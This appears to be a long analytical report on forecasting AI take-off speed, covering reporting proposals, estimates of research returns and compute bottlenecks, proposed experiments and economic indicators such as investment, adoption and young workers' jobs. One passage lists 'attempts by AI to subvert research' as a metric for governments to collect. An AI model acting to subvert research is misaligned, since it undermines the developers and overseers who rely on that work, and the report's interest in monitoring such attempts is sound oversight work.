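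### Proposals for better reporting

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies report detailed, sensitive figures to the government and more general ones to the public. In the United States, companies could share the detailed figures voluntarily with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has technical partnerships with the industry. If they refused, the government might use the Defense Production Act to require them to share the figures.

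Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some measures confidentially and combine them into industry-wide averages. Averages protect commercial secrets, but they can hide the case that matters most for take-off speed, which is one company pulling away from the rest. If AI speeds up research by 1.2 times at four companies and by 3 times at a fifth, the average is 1.56, which could be mistaken for modest progress everywhere. The government needs each company's figures, and the public should at least see the highest one, without the company's name.

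CSET's participants disagreed about whether reporting should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government said that companies were often willing to share information informally, and worried that a legal duty would put lawyers in charge of what companies shared. A law could also fix a list of indicators that soon went out of date. However, a purely voluntary system lets companies stop reporting just when their figures become alarming or commercially valuable. A law could make reporting compulsory and let an agency revise the list, which would address the concern about outdated indicators but not the one about lawyers.

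Someone also has to check the figures, since a company might understate automation because it fears regulation or overstate it to impress investors. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside certain companies, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. Employees could be another check, but most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and it is not illegal to automate research at a dangerous speed. SB 53 includes protections designed for employees of AI companies, and Toner and colleagues suggest that other lawmakers consider similar ones.

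For confidential reporting to governments, Chan, Padarath and colleagues favour metrics on AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and capital's share of spending. Governments should also collect researchers' hours, at least as totals for each team. A company's accounts will show that it is spending more on machines, but governments will need the hours to see whether its researchers still decide what to try next.

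## Testing whether AI progress feeds on itself

A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down. Suppose each round of improvements makes the AI researchers 50 per cent more productive but uses up the easiest ideas, so the next round takes twice as much work. That round will last 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 times as long as the one before. If the next round takes only 25 per cent more work, it will last 0.83 times as long, and progress will accelerate.

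In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), even full automation may not cause an intelligence explosion, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly or the research may run short of something else it needs. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about such an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and chips. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't answer this, because Anthropic is still adding both.

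### The returns to research

The returns to research, or *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Software here means everything that goes into an AI system except computing power ("compute"), including algorithms and training data. Its efficiency doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability.

Most estimates of *r* rest on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

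growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*ᵃ ÷ *A*ᵇ

Here *A* is software efficiency, *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *a* is 0.6, progress is only 1.5 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel out, so *A* must grow *a* ÷ *b* times as fast as *E*. Therefore *r* = *a* ÷ *b*.

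Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles whenever *A* does. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power (*a* − *b*). If *r* is above 1, *a* is larger than *b*, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, which is the fizzle that CSET's workshop described. Even in an explosion, *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

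Chan and colleagues work through a case with *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then, what would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The timing depends on *a* as well as *r*. An *a* of 1.40 means doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work. With *a* = 0.6 and the same *r*, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

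### An estimate from company figures

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for Epoch AI, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Based on studies of language models, they put growth in software efficiency at about threefold a year. In natural logarithms, which make growth rates easy to combine, these growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1.

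To combine compute and staff into one measure of research input, Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of 0.67, because it takes about two-thirds of research spending. They assumed that a company spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, repeats their figure of about 1.15 for the growth of the combined input. Then

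*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The return of 0.96 is close to the threshold, but it comes from doubling staff and compute together. AI researchers add labour without adding chips. With these weights, doubling labour alone counts as a third of a doubling of research input, so the relevant return for a software-driven explosion is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. On this estimate, the feedback loop would die out quickly.

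Ho and Whitfill got higher estimates when they measured research input by counting published papers or their authors. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21, all of it above the threshold. The paper-based measure presumably grew more slowly than OpenAI's chips and staff, and slower growth in research input implies a larger return for the same software progress. But the number of chips was also growing rapidly in those years. If labour accounts for only a third of the progress, even the estimate of 1.9 falls to about 0.6.

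### Forethought's case for an explosion

The best-known argument that *r* is high enough is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, from the research organisation Forethought. The paper compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research workforce. Efficiency's doubling time ranges from 25 days for AI that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition, and Eth and Davidson settle on about six months for language models. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which in their model implies an *r* above 1.

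Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an estimate for computer vision, the area with the best data, and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | *r* after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces smarter AI, worth as much as doubling the gain | 2.8 |
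| Developers also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger clusters arrive to open up new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range around the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6. They think an explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but they give only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They also give about a 20 per cent chance that it would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario.

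Two of these adjustments largely determine the final figure. Without the doubling for smarter AI, which Davidson and Houlden base on toy experiments and studies of human productivity, it would be 0.6. The adjustment for compute matters even more. Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* by only a quarter when compute stops growing, but the reasoning from OpenAI's budget implies a two-thirds reduction, which would leave a final figure of about 0.5.

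Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips. Companies have therefore not been able to run more of these experiments each year, yet software has kept improving. This is a good reply to the view that past progress came from running ever more large experiments, but it doesn't show that a thousand times as many researchers could make good use of the same number of experiments.

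An *r* below 1 would not guarantee a slow take-off either. In Forethought's model, full automation first makes software progress about eight times as fast, and *r* determines what happens next. If *r* were 0.6 and the model's other settings stayed at their medians, software efficiency would still double about eleven times in the first year, compared with four times a year before full automation. Observers would see progress speed up greatly that year even though the feedback was weakening.

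### How far researchers can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops extra labour from helping. Forethought's model sets it at exactly 1. The table shows how much total research input grows when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, if compute starts with a weight of 0.67.

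| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | About 170 times | No limit |
| 1 | 2.1 times | About 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.9 times | About 4 times | 7 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, with an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This limit would be higher than the 7 in the table if labour and compute started with roughly equal weights. A 30-fold acceleration would still be dramatic, so someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can also expect a fast take-off for a while.

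The top and bottom rows are close to actual estimates. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips as relative prices changed. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute. When they counted only how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10, effectively zero. Data from the same companies therefore seem to support either an explosion or a hard bottleneck, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

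Eth and Davidson suggest that better software could loosen the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues explain that it might not, because better software makes experiments and training more efficient in the same proportion. If a useful experiment has to be a tenth of the size of the largest training run, it will keep using a tenth as many chips as that run, however efficient both become. The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to predict what will work in large models.

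### How fast software is improving

All these estimates also depend on the rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. Ho reviews the evidence on this rate for Epoch AI. Researchers usually estimate it by picking a level of capability and plotting how much training compute models needed to reach it in successive years. They have few models to plot, and companies seldom disclose how much compute their models used. Across the studies, the error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

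The next table shows what several rates would imply for *r*. The third column counts only staff as research input, which grows by 0.86 log units a year, as Tadepalli assumes. The fourth uses the combined figure of 1.15, and the last multiplies the result by 0.33 because compute stays fixed.

| Measure of software progress | Growth a year | *r*, staff only | *r*, staff and compute | With compute fixed |
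|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model that reaches a set score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a set level | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gains that do not depend on the size of the model | 1.1-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

With compute fixed, every row is below 1, and even the top of Ho's range gives only about 1.1. Better measurements of software progress are therefore unlikely to convince someone who accepts the one-third weight on labour that an explosion is probable. Which row is correct matters much more to someone who thinks labour can easily replace compute.

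The third row comes from a team led by Hans Gundlach, which retrained old kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. A modern design, the transformer, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extrapolating to the size of recent models, the team estimated an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. Much of the apparent stream of new discoveries may therefore be the effect of scaling up a few old ones. If so, progress would slow once compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers a company had. But the team's extrapolation spans a 100,000-fold increase in compute, and the pattern might not hold that far.

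### Other weaknesses in the estimates

Ideas also cross between fields. Language models use residual connections, a design that came from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers who developed it. Figures for OpenAI also leave out the university research it draws on. The numbers of university staff and chips have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of *r*.

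The company-based estimate also assumes that software improved at a constant rate. Reasoning models may have increased that rate, and an average over several years would hide the increase. On the other hand, developers can tune models to benchmarks, which makes software look better than it is.

The model's treatment of parallel work is perhaps its least realistic part, since taken literally it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress at once. Some discoveries have to come in sequence, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If six improvements each required a three-month run based on the result of the last, they would take 18 months regardless of the number of researchers. Companies might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much a model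 can be improved this way.

### Two calculations from autumn 2026

Tadepalli tries to avoid treating many mediocre researchers as equal to a brilliant one. In this model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The computing power needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough, or a fixed stock of chips will support too few AI researchers. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the first requirement and 1.07 for the second, and both must exceed 1. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

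Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for learning everything else. The central figure of 1.07 is fragile because it averages four measures of progress, including the very low one from Gundlach's team. Leaving that one out would raise it to about 1.26. A stronger objection from forecasters who expect a slow take-off is that the model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges.

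Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived has been around 9 per cent a point, though it has been rising. The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's trial showed how wrong such reports can be. This indicator is still more useful than the share of code that AI writes, because it has a stated threshold and a company could repeat the calculation every few months with better data.

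Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also ask for a breakdown of research spending across people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would replace many of the guesses used to estimate *r*, but they would still come from years in which compute and labour grew together, so separating the effects of the two requires experiments.

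### Three proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data. A team could train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Suppose new algorithms alone cut the compute needed 4-fold and new data alone cut it 25-fold. Ho and Whitfill think this result would make an intelligence explosion less likely, because inventing a better algorithm doesn't improve the data. But Ho also suggests that AI might cause an explosion just by building better training environments. The team should therefore record where the new data came from. The result favours a slow take-off if human experts wrote most of the data, but forecasters who expect a fast take-off could reasonably cite it as support if AI generated and checked the data.

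University researchers could run this experiment on small models, though only companies have the data used to train the best ones. Gundlach's team did part of the work by retraining old designs, but relied on an estimate from earlier research for data.

Their second proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much they discover. Varying the amount of labour would be worthwhile too. A team with ten times the AI labour and the same chips should achieve 2.1 times as much if the elasticity is 1, and 1.9 times as much if it is 0.83. No realistic trial could detect that difference. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are about 10 and 4, a difference that a trial might detect. Hiring that many people would be impractical, but a company can now run thousands of AI agents.

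People who expect compute to prevent an explosion should change their minds if the heavily staffed teams kept pulling ahead without extra chips, and people who expect a software-driven explosion should change theirs if those teams levelled off. AI companies are best placed to run the trial, although universities could try it with small models and cheap agents. Chan and colleagues reviewed evidence on compute in September 2026 that included no such trial, and they wrote that settling the question would take more data.

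The third experiment would test whether discoveries made with small models also work in large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an early attempt. In a language model with 165 million parameters, tiny by current standards, three innovations that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of about 3.5. Earlier research found that innovations that need scale, above all the transformer, reduce compute 10- to 50-fold or more in large models, but Josephson's team found that they helped little or even did harm in small ones. Josephson concludes that an explosion would be harder than it might seem.

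Davidson replied that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson answered that what leading companies call a small experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips. Both could be right, since they disagree partly about what size of experiment counts as small.

Josephson's team also tested innovations that were already famous, so their study can't measure how many ideas looked excellent in small models but failed in large ones and were never adopted. A fairer test would take, say, 50 new ideas, have researchers or AI systems predict from small runs how much each will help, and then try all of them at several larger scales. Accurate predictions would weaken the case for a compute bottleneck. If the predictions failed at each new scale, extra AI researchers would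 mostly add to the queue for chips. Universities and public computing centres could cover the lower scales, but only the leading companies could run the largest tests. Those companies probably hold years of relevant records, which an outside auditor could check for far less than new runs would cost.

### Whether to study real research tasks instead

One of Ho and Whitfill's readers doubted that such experiments were the right approach. The reader would instead study the tasks that AI would have to take over and identify what prevents it from doing so, such as its need for huge amounts of data, its trouble with unfamiliar situations or its inability to learn on the job. Researchers could then measure how quickly AI is improving on each.

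The objection is partly about whether AI can take over a researcher's work, which is a separate question from whether AI's discoveries will come fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Two forecasters could agree that full automation will arrive in 2028 and still disagree about *r*.

But the reader's approach would test an assumption in Tadepalli's calculation. Tadepalli infers how much research AI can do from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the research that people still do. Yet the agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments unaided but failed at judging which ones were worth running. If that kind of judgement improves more slowly than the time horizon, Tadepalli's figure of 3.45 is too high, and automation could be the bottleneck.

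Research on real tasks is also cheaper, and outsiders can do more of it. A government with a modest budget should probably pay for repeated tests of research judgement and ask companies for the spending figures that Cunningham and colleagues want. If it can also persuade a company to lend chips or open its records, it should start by testing whether small experiments predict large ones, because much of the disagreement about compute depends on the answer.

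## Reading investment, adoption and economic growth

Anyone can look up figures for investment, jobs and output without an AI company's permission, and governments have long experience of interpreting them. But these figures measure AI's effects on the world, which may lag years behind its capabilities. People have long disagreed about whether they would give any warning of a fast take-off, in a dispute that began over the growth of world output.

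### Doublings of world output

Christiano called a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output normally grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano expected the four-year doubling to come first because the weaker predecessors of any world-changing AI would already be worth a great deal.

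This view has some historical support. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, world output has almost always doubled in 4*n* years before it first doubled in *n* years. The exceptions fall between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period with no written economic records.

Yudkowsky expected economic output to stay on trend almost to the end, partly because of bureaucracy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so AI that did it in an hour would hardly get the vaccine to patients any sooner. He expected regulators and cautious firms to hold back every system too weak to get around them, and the first system strong enough to do so would do more than raise growth.

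Ordinary economic growth is stronger evidence against an imminent AI transformation for someone who agrees with Christiano than for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky. Suppose two people each see a 20 per cent chance that AI will transform the world within two years, and then learn that output grew by its usual 3 per cent. The first agrees with Christiano and thinks such growth has a 10 per cent chance of occurring if a transformation is that close and a 95 per cent chance otherwise. This person's estimate drops below 3 per cent. The second agrees with Yudkowsky and puts the 10 per cent figure at 90 per cent instead, so this person's estimate drops only to 19 per cent.

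Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI before economic growth accelerates. One reason is that a political faction might gain a lot from a single AI adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run, whereas firms will automate millions of jobs only when AI costs less than the workers. Another is that conquest can be quicker than industrial change. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and by 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

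Christiano replied that firms can develop AI products far faster than earlier products, so each generation could speed up the economy before a much better one arrives. He also objected to the historical comparison, and Kokotajlo takes that objection seriously. The conquests show that power can shift without faster growth, but they are a weaker guide to timing because European powers had no invention they could copy onto millions of computers overnight.

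Even steady progress in AI could surprise someone who watches only total output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 per cent of output and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
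| Growth of total output | 3.2% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 16% | 37% | 78% | 129% |

The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but total growth looks ordinary for three years. Output more than doubles over years 4 to 7, before the first one-year doubling in year 8, so this is a slow take-off by Christiano's definition. A government that acted on the 7.8 per cent figure would have about three years before year 8, when the economy more than doubles.

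Some economists expect no such surge even if AI becomes extremely capable. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree with technologists that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline. At 5 per cent, output takes 14 years to double. If they are right about both capabilities and growth, capabilities would take off fast but neither of Christiano's doublings would occur, so his definition couldn't be used to classify the take-off as fast or slow.

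### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before growth exploded. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, counts the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. In the model behind the tests, everything depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour and other inputs. In simplified form,

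growth of output = *s* × growth of information capital + (1 − *s*) × growth of everything else

where *s* is the share of income that goes to information capital, and its growth includes improvements in quality. Suppose information capital grows by 20 per cent a year and nothing else grows. If *s* is 5 per cent, output grows by 1 per cent. If *s* is 80 per cent, output grows by 16 per cent, and some of the extra output pays for more computers, so information capital starts to grow faster too.

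Whether *s* rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which also determines whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, firms shift towards the input that is getting cheaper, and its share of income climbs towards 100 per cent. If it is below 1, that input's share shrinks, and the slowest-growing input eventually determines the growth rate. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years.

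Nordhaus ran six tests on American data. Four were negative or ambiguous:

- The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was too close to 1 to tell which side it was on.
- Total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital can't account for, grew by only 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, well below its peak in the 1950s.
- Capital was not growing ever faster relative to output.
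- Industries outside information technology showed no surge in productivity, as they should if official figures were missing large gains from better technology.

The two weakly positive tests were capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital, both of which were rising. Capital's share of income had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent once that share reaches about 80 per cent. The share was roughly 40 per cent in 2015, so at the same rate it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years.

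That date deserves little weight, because a straight-line projection assumes that the rise will not speed up, and forecasters disagree about whether it will. Nordhaus also acknowledges that nobody understands well why capital's share has risen, and that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the rise. The tests are more useful as a list of things to keep checking.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

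In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) turned this idea into a public dashboard, the Takeoff Tracker, which it renamed the Transformation Tracker within weeks. It tracks 12 US series, updated monthly. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) explains that the team kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. The team dropped the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because it had no reliable, regular estimates of them. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because growth driven by machines could eventually push that ratio down rather than up.

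| Indicator | Score on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour worked | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share of the whole supply chain for electronics | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
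| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. It reached the same verdict in June, when it scored two indicators as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral. By July only the interest rate score had changed, from neutral to mild. The lab's comment on it stayed word for word the same, saying that rates were elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. The rate had presumably crossed a cut-off without changing much.

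To score a series, the team fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates thousands of paths the series might have taken if its trend had gone flat in 2010. It then compares the latest one-year average with those paths. It counts an average above 95 per cent of the paths as strong evidence, one above 80 per cent as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20 per cent as contradictory evidence.

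The choice of a flat trend explains both strong scores. Suppose capital's share stood at 40 per cent in 2010, had been rising by 0.3 points a year, and continued at that rate to reach 44.8 per cent in 2026. If 95 per cent of the simulated paths end below 42 per cent, the score is strong, even though the share is rising no faster than it was before 2010. The team chose a flat trend deliberately, so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. But people who expect gradual change predicted that the old trend would continue, so the score gives them no reason to reconsider. Comparing the same reading with an extension of the old trend would show whether capital's share had begun to rise faster, and an analyst should look at both comparisons.

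If all 12 series just fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about a fifth of them, or 2.4, would score mild or strong by chance. Six did, which is more than expected, but several of the series overlap and two were rising long before modern AI.

Productivity growth is a better test of an economy-wide take-off because a steady existing trend cannot produce a strong score by itself, but it is slow to register a change. Suppose productivity growth jumps from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent in January, and a strong score requires a one-year average of 3.5 per cent. The average reaches that level after eight months, and statisticians need more time to publish the figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect about one year to pass between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. Even if productivity growth jumped at the start of that year, the strong score would come when most of the year was over.

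This delay follows from the tracker's purpose. The team chose direct measures of economic impact, where the effects of a transformation should ultimately show up, over leading indicators that it considers more speculative. This choice makes false alarms less likely, but readers would also learn of a real transformation later.

The real interest rate is the main exception, since it can respond to expectations. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and will demand a higher return on savings. Interest rates could therefore rise before output does. But they can reflect only what investors believe, and a forecaster who expects a sudden take-off can answer that most investors have not considered that possibility.

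Capital's share of a supply chain is a less familiar indicator, but it is closely relevant to Cotra's version of a slow take-off, in which machines must take over the physical work behind AI. Suppose a customer pays $100 for electronics. The maker spends $30 on wages, keeps $30 as a return on its capital, and pays $40 to suppliers, who divide it equally between wages and returns. Owners of capital receive $50 in total, so capital's share is 50 per cent. At 100 per cent, machines would be making machines without paid labour at any stage. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, which is evidence that production has not started to move towards that point.

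### Spending on chips and data centres

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, arranges public data in the order in which earlier general-purpose technologies affected the economy. Capabilities improved and costs fell first, investment and adoption followed, and productivity and employment changed last. If AI follows the same order, investment should give earlier warning than national output.

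Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that investment in data centres, including the chips and other equipment inside them, has risen sharply. They expect it to rise further as work on many announced data centres picks up.

Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, gets most of its revenue from data centres. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it reported net income of about $73 billion on revenue of about $130 billion, so more than half of what its customers paid was profit. Carollo and colleagues report that prices have also risen for other direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. A company can therefore spend twice as much without getting twice the computing power, so an analyst should track chips as well as spending.

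The large technology firms' reported capital spending also includes warehouses, offices and other things unrelated to AI, and may leave out the data centres they lease. Soto and colleagues suggest checking it against official figures for data-centre construction and investment in computers. Construction spending changes early, because data centres are built before servers are installed, but it excludes the equipment that accounts for most of the value. Investment in computers includes that equipment, along with ordinary office machines.

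Building data centres also raises output directly, whether or not they prove useful. Investment in software and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, although equipment imports offset much of this in some quarters. Analysts looking for AI's effects on the economy should subtract that contribution first. Otherwise, faster growth from building and equipping data centres could be mistaken for a rise in productivity.

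Rising investment shows that AI companies have resources and confident backers, but not what those backers expect. One investor may expect an intelligence explosion and another a very large software business with more than a billion users, and both will buy chips. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which also needed enormous investment and took decades to transform factories. If an analyst thinks spending has a 90 per cent chance of rising next year on the fast view and an 80 per cent chance on the slow view, a rise favours the fast view by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

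A fall would be somewhat more informative, since a shortage of chips could hold back research as well as sales. But Soto and colleagues point out that a slowdown could mean builders had met demand, investors had lowered their expectations, or borrowing had become harder. Forecasters who expect better software to drive a take-off on a fixed stock of chips would not have to change their minds.

### Using AI and reorganising around it

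Adoption matters most to forecasters who expect a slow take-off, because they expect its pace to depend on how long workplaces take to change once capable tools exist. Estimates of adoption differ widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, cites Census Bureau data in which about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries at about the same time, in which 69 per cent of businesses reported using AI.

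Some of the gap could come from firm size. For example, an economy might have 900 firms with 10 workers each and 100 firms with 1,000 each. If 135 of the small firms and 45 of the large ones use AI, 18 per cent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 43 per cent of all workers. The survey questions also matter. The Census Bureau asks about use in the previous two weeks, and it counts a firm as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up an email or AI agents handle every invoice.

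Depth of use is harder to measure and more relevant. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found adoption "widespread but shallow", with measured productivity gains smaller than those executives perceived. Carollo and colleagues likewise report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The slow view predicts these findings for this stage, but we would also expect them shortly before a take-off that began inside AI companies.

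If an insurance company gives its claims staff a chatbot and they write letters faster, the company counts as an adopter. But it has reorganised only when it changes who approves a claim, how many people it hires and what it trains them to do. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that gains on single tasks do not automatically raise productivity or wages, because so much depends on complementary investments. Surveys could ask about reorganisation directly, for example whether a firm has removed an approval step or rewritten a job description because of AI.

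The delay between capability and adoption would be an even better test of the slow view. For a given kind of work, an analyst could record when AI first did it reliably and when half of large firms had reorganised to use AI for it. If the delay was eight years for one kind of work and seven for the next, the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would still be slowing adoption. If it fell from eight years to one, that would be much harder to reconcile with their view, even if overall adoption was still low.

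Economists also disagree about whether AI has raised national productivity yet. In March 2026, Imas interpreted a large upward revision of the official figures as a sign of gains from AI in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June, think the recent pickup is mostly due to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The timing favours their explanation, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI in the latest quarters.

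Comparing industries can help show whether AI is raising productivity growth. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in industries that are more exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but those industries were already growing faster. A widening gap would be better evidence. For example, if productivity growth rose from 2.5 to 4 per cent a year in the most exposed industries but stayed at 1 per cent in the least exposed, AI would be a plausible cause. So far, the trends have stayed fairly steady.

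### Young workers

The clearest possible effect of AI on jobs is among people starting their careers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 firms using records from ADP, which handles the pay of one in six American workers. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the team could identify. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, that added up to a fall of about 12 per cent and a rise of about 7 per cent.

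Among workers of all ages the difference is small, with growth of 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 per cent of the sample. The team left out firms that opened or closed during the period, so these figures can't show whether new companies are employing fewer people from the start.

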